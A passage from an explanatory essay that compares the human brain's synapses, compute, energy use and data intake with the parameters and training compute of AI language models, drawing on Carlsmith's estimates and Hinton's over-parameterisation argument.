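A synapse might have more than one adjustable number. Synapses differ in the size of their effect, how likely they are to release neurotransmitter, and how quickly they recover. If learning could set these three properties separately, the gap would triple. But Bartol and colleagues note that a synapse's size, chance of release and strength are highly correlated, so these properties probably don't vary independently enough to count as three.

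### Shared and repeated weights

Computers can use one set of weights in many places. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same small filter of weights at every point in an image. A layer with 64 filters, each covering a square of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, has 1,728 weights. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 points, so the layer would need about 87 million weights if each point had its own set.

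The brain can't share weights like this because it has no known way to keep distant synapses equal. The visual cortex needs separate circuits to detect an edge in the upper left of the visual field and the same edge in the lower right. For this kind of processing, a synapse could be worth as little as 1/50,000 of a parameter.

The effect on the whole brain is much smaller. By rough estimates, vision uses about 30% of the cortex, or some 50 trillion synapses. Even if sharing could shrink the visual cortex to almost nothing, the brain would still have 150 trillion synapses, and the ratio would fall only from 125 to about 94. Touch and hearing also use maps with many similar circuits, so the full correction could be somewhat larger. The brain already avoids some of the duplication by moving the eyes to bring each part of a scene into the small central area of sharpest vision.

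Transformers also share weights, applying the same ones at every position in a text. For language, this gives them little advantage over the brain, because a person hears words one after another and can process each with the same circuits. A transformer can process a thousand words of a prompt at once, while a listener takes several minutes, but neither needs a separate set of connections for each position.

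Brains also reuse their circuits while working on a single problem. A signal takes roughly 10 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, so it can take about a hundred steps in a second, many of them through neurons it has already visited. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with its own weights, and a token passes through each layer once. Looped models are more like the brain in this respect because they send each token through the same block of layers several times. Ten layers used four times do as much computation as forty ordinary layers of the same size, with a quarter of the parameters.

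If a brain passes its signals through the same circuit ten times where an ordinary transformer would use ten separate layers, each synapse does as much computation as ten parameters, which moves the comparison in the brain's favour. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse should count for on this basis, and the correction applies only to computation, because reusing a synapse doesn't let it store more. Reasoning models have reduced the difference. Each token they write while working on an answer takes another pass through the whole network, so they too can spend more steps on a hard problem without more parameters.

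### Which parameters to count

Total parameters are a better guide than active parameters to how much a mixture-of-experts model can store. In the first version of Li's study of obscure facts, total parameters accounted for 79% of the variation in recall among these models, and active parameters accounted for 51%. In the revised version, the figures are 67% and 41%.

These percentages exaggerate the difference. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that when Li estimated one model's size from the others, he was typically off by a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, which used only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. If only active parameters stored facts, capacity should have fallen by a factor of about 11, but it fell by a factor of 1.3.

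The distinction between total and active parameters also applies to the brain. A neuron that averages one spike per second has only about a 10% chance of firing in any given tenth of a second, so most synapses are idle at any moment, but they still store what the brain has learned. Comparing all of the brain's synapses with only a model's active parameters gives ratios in the thousands, which overstate how much knowledge the brain can store relative to the model.

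A model's capacity depends less on numerical precision than its file size suggests. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits without losing any knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A synapse with 26 distinguishable sizes has a precision of about 4.7 bits, which falls between these two levels. By that standard it is slightly coarse for a parameter, though models trained at low precision from the start may lose less capacity than models rounded afterwards.

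Many parameters also evidently contribute little to ordinary prediction. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed more than 100 billion weights from models with about 175 billion, and the models predicted text almost as well as before. However, a model can lose many facts with only a small rise in average loss.

The brain prunes its synapses during childhood. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity* gives the usual timetable for humans: synapse density rises until the age of two or three, stays level until about five and then falls until puberty. The adult count therefore includes only the synapses that survived, while a published parameter count normally describes a model before any pruning. If 60% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights could be pruned without much harm, counting only the remaining weights would raise the ratio of synapses to parameters from 125 to about 310.

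Distillation can shrink a model further. Developers train a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, and the small model often acquires much of the larger one's skill. The small model can't acquire all of the larger one's knowledge, because it has less room to store facts.

### Facts and skills per parameter

Li's study shows that models of a given size have improved much faster at reasoning than at recalling facts. He analysed 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. On his own factual questions, the average gain for models of the same size was 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement. On SimpleQA, another test of facts, the gain was 0.03 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, it was about 2 points a month, or 24 points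 in a year.

To test the result for facts, Benjamin and Lawrence allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and left out the open-weight models that Li had used to set the difficulty of the questions. Recall still stayed flat. The evidence on skills is somewhat weaker, because Li relied on developers' published scores for only 30 models, and developers may train their models with well-known tests in mind.

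Li's explanation is that a skill is a procedure, and researchers can find shorter procedures or better ways to teach them, but newer methods have not reduced the space needed to store an obscure fact.

This leaves no single ratio for converting synapses to parameters. Other researchers claim that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, a pattern they call the "densing law". Benjamin and Lawrence doubt the exact rate, but if it were right, capability per parameter would grow about elevenfold in a year. A ratio based on what people and models can do would then need constant revision, whereas one based on stored facts could have stayed the same since 2023.

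Many of a frontier model's parameters probably store facts that hardly any person knows, such as the research fields of thousands of little-known computer scientists. A model that only had to match a person's skills could be smaller, perhaps by a large factor, which would raise the ratio of synapses in the brain to parameters in the model by the same factor.

### What the rest of the brain does

The brain does many things that a language model doesn't, such as moving and balancing the body, regulating breathing and temperature, and processing sights, sounds and sensations. A fairer comparison would include only the parts of the brain that do the same job as the model.

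Broca's area and Wernicke's area are two regions of the cortex that are especially important for language. They make up roughly 6% of the cortex, based on the number of standard anatomical areas they cover. If they also hold 6% of the 164 trillion synapses counted in the neocortex in 2001, they have about 10 trillion. That would be only 6 synapses for each parameter in DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about 2 for each parameter in GPT-5.5 if Li's estimate is right.

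That correction favors the models too much. Damage to these two areas can take away a person's speech or understanding, but a person who explains a proof or plans a journey relies on much more of the brain. Frontier models also write programs and solve mathematical problems, and many can interpret images, which people do using areas outside the language areas. The right share of the brain to compare with a model is somewhere between 6% of the cortex and all of it, so this is one of the largest uncertainties in the comparison.

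Comparing single abilities doesn't settle the matter either, because even within the cortex the ratio of synapses to parameters depends heavily on which ability is compared. For language it came out in single digits. For speech recognition it is more than 7,000 to 1. The parts of the cortex that process sound take up about 7% of it, or some 11 trillion synapses, while OpenAI's Whisper model has roughly 1.5 billion parameters and can transcribe clear English about as well as people can. However, people also use those parts of the cortex to locate sounds, recognise voices and follow one conversation in a noisy room, so Whisper does only some of the same work.

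### Bees and birds

If raw counts were a good guide to ability, they should at least predict it among animals, whose brains consist of similar parts. One half-serious proposal measures AI models in bees, with one bee equal to a billion parameters. GPT-3 becomes "GPT-175bee", which puts it about level with a hedgehog or a quail, and the human neocortex comes to about 140,000 bees.

The figure for the bee multiplies about 140,000 neurons, in the part of its brain most involved in learning, by 7,000 synapses each. But 7,000 is an estimate for neurons in the human cortex. In 2024, researchers finished mapping the brain of an adult fruit fly and found about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, or about 360 per neuron. If bees have a similar number of synapses per neuron, one bee would equal about 50 million parameters, and GPT-3 would equal about 3,500 bees. The figures for other animals also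 multiply neurons by 7,000, so the scale ranks animals by their number of neurons.

The number of synapses or parameters doesn't predict what a brain or model can do. Honeybees can learn to choose whichever of two patterns matches one they have just seen, and can apply the rule to new patterns. They also find their way home across several kilometres. If one parameter counts as one synapse, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was about the size of one bee's brain. It could write a readable paragraph but couldn't navigate as a bee does. Several hives of bees have as many synapses in total as a human neocortex, yet they can't hold a conversation. We can infer little from the total without knowing how the connections are arranged and what evolution or training has shaped them to do.

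Birds are a better test because some of their abilities overlap with those of apes. Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2016) counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species and found them very densely packed. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of the brain that corresponds to the cortex. A rhesus monkey has about 1.7 billion in its cortex, although its whole brain is several times as heavy. This helps explain how parrots and crows can be so clever with such small brains, and suggests that neuron count is a better guide to ability than brain weight.

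It is still only a rough guide. Ravens have about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, around a fifth of the number in a chimpanzee's cortex. Yet they do as well as chimpanzees on a standard test of self-control, in which an animal has to reach around a transparent barrier for food instead of grabbing straight at it. Ravens may need fewer neurons for such tasks, or the test may be too easy to show what the chimpanzee's extra neurons are for. Ravens might also make up some of the difference by having more synapses per neuron, since the count covered only neurons.

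## The brain's compute beside that of frontier models

Counts of synapses and parameters don't show how often each one is used. A model that writes 100 tokens a second uses each of its active parameters 100 times a second, while the average synapse carries a signal less than once a second. Comparing compute accounts for this difference, but it requires expressing the brain's activity in FLOP/s, a unit made for computers.

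The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. A shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the question to building a bridge. The number of bricks in an old bridge is enough to build a new one, though a better design might need fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, no single number of bricks is equivalent to it. Similarly, the brain may have no exact equivalent in FLOP/s, but a certain number may still be enough to do what it does.

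### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives the most weight to a method that follows the signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a neuron affects the rest of the brain only through the signals the neuron sends. A model that reproduced those signals could therefore do the brain's work, even if it left out most of the cell's chemistry. The main part of the calculation multiplies three numbers:

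FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per signal

A signal here means one spike arriving at one synapse. Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. A simple model can represent a signal's effect on the next neuron with about one FLOP by adding the synapse's strength to a running total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal in case the effect is more complicated, so the range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

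A brain model also has to include the computation that determines when each neuron fires. Carlsmith budgets between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The high figure is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents that produce a spike, but Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary. Including firing decisions at most doubles the total, which is a small change in a range this wide.

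If the brain has 200 trillion synapses and its neurons fire an average of 0.3 times per second, its synapses carry 6 × 10¹³ signals per second. At 10 FLOP per signal, halfway between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, that is 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000. Uncertainty about the number of synapses and spikes accounts for a factor of 100, and uncertainty about how many FLOP to assign to each signal accounts for the other factor of 100. Better counts of synapses and spikes would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty.

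Learning needs compute too, because it changes the synapses. Carlsmith calls this compute a significant source of uncertainty but thinks it probably fits in the same range, partly because many of the changes happen slowly, so a model wouldn't have to recalculate them at every spike. In an artificial network, learning triples the compute per token. If it did the same in the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would become 3 × 10¹⁵. Carlsmith also considers signals that don't travel as spikes through ordinary synapses, such as other chemical signals, local electric fields, and signals from cells other than neurons. These may matter for thought, but most are slower, less precise or less common than ordinary signals, so modelling them should add little to the total.

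### Reasons for higher and lower figures

Matching the brain might take much more compute if the exact timing of its activity matters. A model would then have to update every synapse at short, regular intervals instead of only when a spike arrives. With one update per millisecond, 200 trillion synapses need 2 × 10¹⁷ updates per second, which is above Carlsmith's range. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep network to imitate a single rat neuron. Carlsmith calculates that using a network like that for every neuron could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, though much of the detail it reproduces may not matter to other neurons.

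There are also reasons to think that less compute would be enough. Neurons are noisy and many do much the same thing, so a model might be able to treat a group of them as one. The brain had to fit into a skull, run on very little energy and evolve from what earlier animals already had, so an engineer starting afresh might find a design that needs less compute. Carlsmith also notes that the same method can overestimate a computer's power. Counting every switching transistor as an operation would give a figure for a chip far above the FLOP/s it can deliver. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones, but admits that it is easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is necessary.

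Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, argues for about 10¹⁴ operations per second, based on 10¹⁴ synapses, one signal per synapse per second and one operation per signal. Cannell thinks Carlsmith's allowance of 100 FLOP per signal has little support, because it rests mostly on one expert's estimate of 40, with a margin for anything Carlsmith had missed. Cannell adds that the operations don't need to be on decimal numbers, so simpler arithmetic would be enough.

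In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, narrows the number of signals to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second and regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. In a discussion with Cannell, Byrnes guessed that less than one FLOP per signal would be enough once programmers had adapted the brain's methods to silicon chips.

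A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts 10¹⁴ signals per second as the better central estimate but objects that the signals are very sparse. At 0.3 spikes per second, only about one synapse in 300 receives a signal in any hundredth of a second, and those synapses are scattered across the brain. Graphics chips get their speed from multiplying large, full blocks of numbers, and they save little time when most of the numbers are zero. A program that did one multiplication and one addition for each of the 200 trillion synapses, 100 times a second, would need 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, several hundred times the number of signals per second. The low estimates therefore apply to software that can skip the idle synapses, or that solves the same problems in a way better suited to the chips.

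### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Another method estimates the compute needed to do the job of one part of the nervous system, then scales up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated that the retina, the layer of neurons at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, synapses, energy use or another measure, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, when it also adapts to changes in light and anticipates where moving objects will go. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would put the whole brain at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. These networks may do far more arithmetic than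 the task requires, so Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence that the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is too low.

Carlsmith does the same calculation for the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because people still recognised images better in some ways, which gives 10¹² FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, and Carlsmith supposes that it uses 1% of its capacity to classify images. The task would then use 0.01–0.1% of the brain's capacity, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes the factor of 100 and the 1% share as "very made-up", so the agreement with the estimate from counting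 signals is only mildly reassuring.

Landauer's principle gives something closer to an upper limit. Under this principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit, about 10²¹ if it used 8-bit numbers, and about 10¹⁹ with the multiplication circuits of 2020. This isn't a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain may not use operations like these, and in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Still, several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far below the limit.

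The last method estimates the brain's compute from how much information it moves around. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain's communication capacity is no better than that of Nvidia's V100 chip, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts estimated that the brain passes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ signals along its connections each second. Supercomputers have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they can follow per second, and AI Impacts applied that ratio to the brain to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The ratio reflects how engineers build supercomputers, and there is no particular reason for a brain to share it. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

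Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, with less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹. These are personal probabilities, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower figures. Still, the estimate remains a reasonable central guess. The objections from Cannell and Byrnes lower it about tenfold, which is well within Carlsmith's range.

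If this estimate is right, powerful enough hardware has existed for years. In 2020, ten V100 chips, at about $10,000 each, could reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached 4 × 10¹⁷. No program of that time came close to doing everything a person can do. Developers lacked the software, which in modern AI comes mainly from training. The compute a brain uses while it learns therefore matters as much as the compute it uses per second.

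### A lifetime and a training run

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 18 years, or 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds. The low and high ends of Carlsmith's range give 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The middle figure is almost exactly the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

Frontier models now take much more compute to train. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He credits rapid progress in algorithms and, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a later clarification that the 10²⁶ figure covers reinforcement learning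 as well as pretraining.

According to Epoch AI's figures, published by Our World in Data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table divides each model's training compute by an 18-year-old's lifetime compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | If the brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
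| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 18,000 | Under 180 | Under 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | 170,000 | 1,700 | 17 |

Training a frontier model has therefore probably taken far more compute than a person's brain uses in growing up. Training a Claude model could have taken less only if the brain's compute is near the top of Carlsmith's range or the training used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

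The figures for models are uncertain too. When a company publishes no figure, Epoch AI tries to estimate one, for example from the number of chips and how long they ran. According to Our World in Data, the figures aren't adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Kaplan's correction applies only to Anthropic's models, and outsiders can't tell whether the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is also too high. If it were ten times too high, the model would still have used about 170 times a person's compute, based on the middle estimate for the brain.

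In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of frontier models, describes how Kaplan's article changed his estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. He had guessed that Anthropic trained them with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that they had about 650 billion active parameters. After the article, he lowered the parameter count to about 450 billion and assumed 60 training tokens per active parameter. By the 6ND rule, that gives 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits Kaplan's limit. Nesov also notes that the word "most" allows exceptions, and considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.

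A person's lifetime compute and a model's training compute don't measure quite the same thing. Lifetime compute includes the brain's work on sleep, balance and digestion as well as all its thinking, because a brain learns while it is in use. Training compute excludes the compute later used to run the model for users, and it usually excludes the developer's experiments and failed runs. Lifetime compute also excludes evolution, which shaped the brain before birth.

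The comparison also depends on the date, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, though the figure is very uncertain. At that rate, a model trained in late 2026 with a person's lifetime compute, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would match one trained by Chinchilla's methods with several thousand times as much.

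### Running speed

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's guess for Opus 4, would use 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s if one copy writes 100 tokens per second. The middle estimate for the brain is 11 times that. Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from about a ninth of the model's rate to 1,100 times that rate. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, at the upper end of what is usual for open-weight models, the middle estimate for the brain is 125 times the model's rate, and the range runs from 1.25 to 12,500 times.

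These ratios depend on how fast a company runs the model. People talk at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 3.5 tokens per second. If the model with 450 billion active parameters generated text at that pace, it would use only 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The brain would use about 300 times as much, or 3 to 30,000 times as much across Carlsmith's range. But a model can process a prompt much faster than it generates text. At 2,000 tokens per second, the same model would use 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than the middle estimate for a brain.

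Compute per token is harder to change than speed. On the middle estimate of the brain's compute, a person who is talking uses clearly more compute per token than a frontier model. A reasoning model narrows the gap when it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer.

Current models also provide evidence that Carlsmith didn't have in 2020. If Nesov's guess is about right, models running at around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure, can write programs and do mathematics that would take a skilled person much longer. That supports Cannell and Byrnes to some extent, but Carlsmith asked about every task a brain can do, and frontier models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

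### Compute per word

A frontier model has probably used at least a hundred times as much total compute as the brain, but the brain uses a lot of compute for each piece of data it learns from. People sometimes call the brain "compute-rich", and the description fits better in this second sense.

Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood. Averaged over 18 years, including sleep, that is one word every 2.8 seconds. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word.

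Training a model takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and a word is about 1.4 tokens. A model with 450 billion active parameters therefore uses 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or 3.8 × 10¹² per word. The table shows the ratio of a person's compute per word to the model's.

| Model | Its compute per word (FLOP) | If the brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion active parameters | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 85 | 8,500 | 850,000 |
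| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 5.9 × 10¹¹ | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 |
| 450 billion active parameters | 3.8 × 10¹² | 7.5 | 750 | 75,000 |

Chinchilla makes the clearest comparison because its total training compute matches a person's on the middle estimate. It was trained on about a trillion words, 5,000 times the person's 200 million, so it used a five-thousandth as much compute per word.

Even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the person uses more compute per word than any of the three models. A model would need about 340 trillion active parameters to match the middle estimate and 3.4 trillion to match the lowest, which is still far more than Nesov's guess for Opus 4.

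A dense model with one parameter for each of the brain's 200 trillion synapses would use about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word in training, which is close to the middle estimate for the brain. At 0.3 spikes per second, the average synapse carries about one signal between one word and the next, and a dense model uses each of its parameters once per token. The two totals should therefore be similar if a signal takes about as much arithmetic as one use of a parameter in training. Carlsmith's range allows the brain's compute per word to be 100 times higher or lower than the middle estimate.

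Most of the brain's compute between two words probably has little to do with the words. Broca's and Wernicke's areas have about 10 trillion synapses, or 5% of the brain's total. If they do 5% of its computing and we count only that share, a person uses about 40 times as much compute per word as the model with 450 billion active parameters. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the person would use less than half as much as the model. Counting only these areas probably corrects too far, as it did for the synapse counts.

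### Counting what people see as data

The ratio also shrinks if sights and sounds count as data, since the same compute is then divided among many more tokens. One common design for image models turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 tokens, one for each square of 16 by 16 pixels. Suppose that a person takes in ten such pictures a second, about as many as people can recognise, and is awake for 16 hours a day. That person would take in about 740 billion tokens by age 18.

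At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain has then used about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, less than a third of what the model with 450 billion active parameters uses. The low end of Carlsmith's range gives about 0.3% of the model's figure, and the high end gives about 30 times that figure. On the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain uses less compute per token than the model if each waking second of experience counts as more than about 560 tokens.

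Ten pictures a second is a high estimate, because someone sitting in a room sees almost the same picture for minutes at a time. An hour of looking at a wall does not teach a person 7 million tokens' worth of information. But counting only words leaves out what children learn by sight, and they learn what a dog is largely by seeing dogs. The claim that the brain is compute-rich is therefore well supported for language, but it becomes weaker the more non-language experience is counted.

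Developers are also becoming more compute-rich in this sense. In reinforcement learning, a model learns largely from text it writes while working on problems, so developers can increase its training compute without any new human writing. On the middle estimate, the model with 450 billion active parameters would need roughly a thousand times as much compute, with the same human text, to match a person's compute per word.

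### Memory and the claim that one gaming GPU could be enough

Carlsmith leaves memory out of the estimates by assuming that a computer has enough of it and can read it fast enough, but notes that memory size and speed are often the limits in practice. Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses in his large brain simulation. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

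The brain uses a synapse's strength where it is stored, while an ordinary computer has to fetch its weights from separate memory chips. At one byte per signal, a computer would have to read 60 terabytes per second to match the brain's 6 × 10¹³ signals per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming graphics card (GPU) when it came out in 2022, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s but reads only about 1 terabyte per second.

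In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming GPU of January 2023, such as that card, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. This assumes that someone already knows how to build such an AI and has spent a few years making it more efficient. The card's raw speed is close to Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Matching Carlsmith's middle estimate would take 12 cards running at full speed. The low end of his range would take an eighth of a card, and the high end 1,200 cards.

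Memory looks like a much bigger obstacle. At one byte per synapse, the brain's synapses would fill 200 terabytes, more than 8,000 times the card's 24 gigabytes. Byrnes replies that the brain has learned far less than its synapses could hold, at most about 100 billion bits once redundancy is removed. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on the card, and the card could read through it about 80 times a second. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second for human behaviour gives this figure some support, since it adds up to only about 10 billion bits in thirty years. But Byrnes's figure is less than a thousandth of the storage visible in synapses under a microscope, and nobody has measured how much a person has learned. If the true figure is a hundred times higher than his, one card can't hold it.

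Byrnes has since extended the guess to training such an AI from scratch. Running at full speed for 18 years, the card would do about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of the middle estimate for a person. To produce an adult mind in one year on the card, the software would have to learn with less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half the lifetime compute at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The claim that one card could run such an AI is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it could train one quickly. Today's models don't settle either claim, because Byrnes expects the AI to use a better algorithm that nobody has found.

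### Energy

A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do up to 624 trillion operations per second on 250 watts under the most favourable conditions, or 2.5 × 10¹² per joule. On these figures, the brain is about 20 times as efficient as the chip. At the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute, the chip is five times as efficient as the brain, and at the high end the brain is 2,000 times as efficient.

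Comparing the energy used in a whole upbringing with that of a whole training run doesn't require an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. A brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in 18 years. At the A100's best efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 11 million kilowatt-hours, about 3,500 times as much. Newer chips do more computation per joule, but no training run keeps its chips at their best efficiency, and data centres also need power for cooling and networks. However, a developer can run thousands of copies of a model after training it once, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

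## The argument that brains are over-parameterised

Brains have an enormous number of connections for each thing they learn. In his lecture slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton estimated that a person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 100,000 synapses for every second of life. A billion seconds is only 32 years, but an 80-year life still gives about 40,000 synapses per second. Hinton concluded that synapses are much easier to get than training examples, so it makes sense for a brain to use a great many of them on each experience.

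### Synapses per word, picture and glance

The ratio is more extreme for language. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, or 280 million tokens. A brain with 200 trillion synapses therefore has a million synapses per word, or about 710,000 per token. A compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. If synapses count as parameters and only language counts as data, the brain has about 14 million times as many parameters as a compute-optimal model trained on the same number of tokens.

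Counting what people see lowers the ratio of synapses to tokens. Ten pictures a second, at 196 tokens each, come to 740 billion tokens by age 18. That gives the brain about 270 synapses per token, which is still 5,400 times the compute-optimal ratio of one parameter for every 20 tokens. To reach that ratio, a person would have to take in about 10 million tokens every waking second.

Raw signals from the senses could supply that many tokens. The light receptors of one eye put out about 1.6 billion bits per second, enough to specify 100 million tokens, so someone who counts raw signals can deny that the brain is over-parameterised. Gwern rejects this way of counting in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, because most of the sensory signal can be predicted from the signal a moment before. Estimates of the useful content of a picture are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Ten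 pictures a second at 1,000 tokens each would supply only a thousandth of the tokens needed.

In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton also measures data by counting each fixation, a pause of the eyes on one spot, as a training example. People make 5 to 10 billion fixations in a lifetime, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses has 10,000 to 20,000 of them per fixation. Hinton tried a similar ratio on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A network with roughly half a billion parameters learned to recognise the digits well.

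| Learner | What counts as data | Parameters or synapses per item |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Tokens | 0.0005 |
| Compute-optimal model | Tokens | 0.05 |
| GPT-3 | Tokens | 0.6 |
| Person aged 18 | Tokens of sight | 270 |
| Hinton's digit network | Images | 8,000 |
| Person over a lifetime | Fixations | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Person aged 18 | Tokens of language | 710,000 |

### What Hinton inferred from the ratio

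In 2020 Hinton told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton* excerpts, that neural networks did surprisingly well with many parameters and little data, but that people did even better. GPT-4 changed his mind because it held so much knowledge in perhaps a hundredth as many connections as the brain. By 2023 he was suggesting that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

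Hinton's more recent version of the argument, in an interview on StarTalk (2026), is milder. He argues that language models have around a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience than a person, so they have to pack a huge amount of knowledge into relatively few connections, which backpropagation does very well. People have many connections but little experience, so they need to learn as much as they can from each event. Hinton takes this difference as one reason to suspect that the brain uses some other method.

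The milder version is easier to defend. A model's knowledge per connection depends on how much text its developers give it as well as on how it learns, and nobody has run backpropagation on a network as large as the brain with as little data as a person gets. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of network size and data. Gwern proposes changing those conditions while keeping the algorithm.

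### The anomalies behind Gwern's essay

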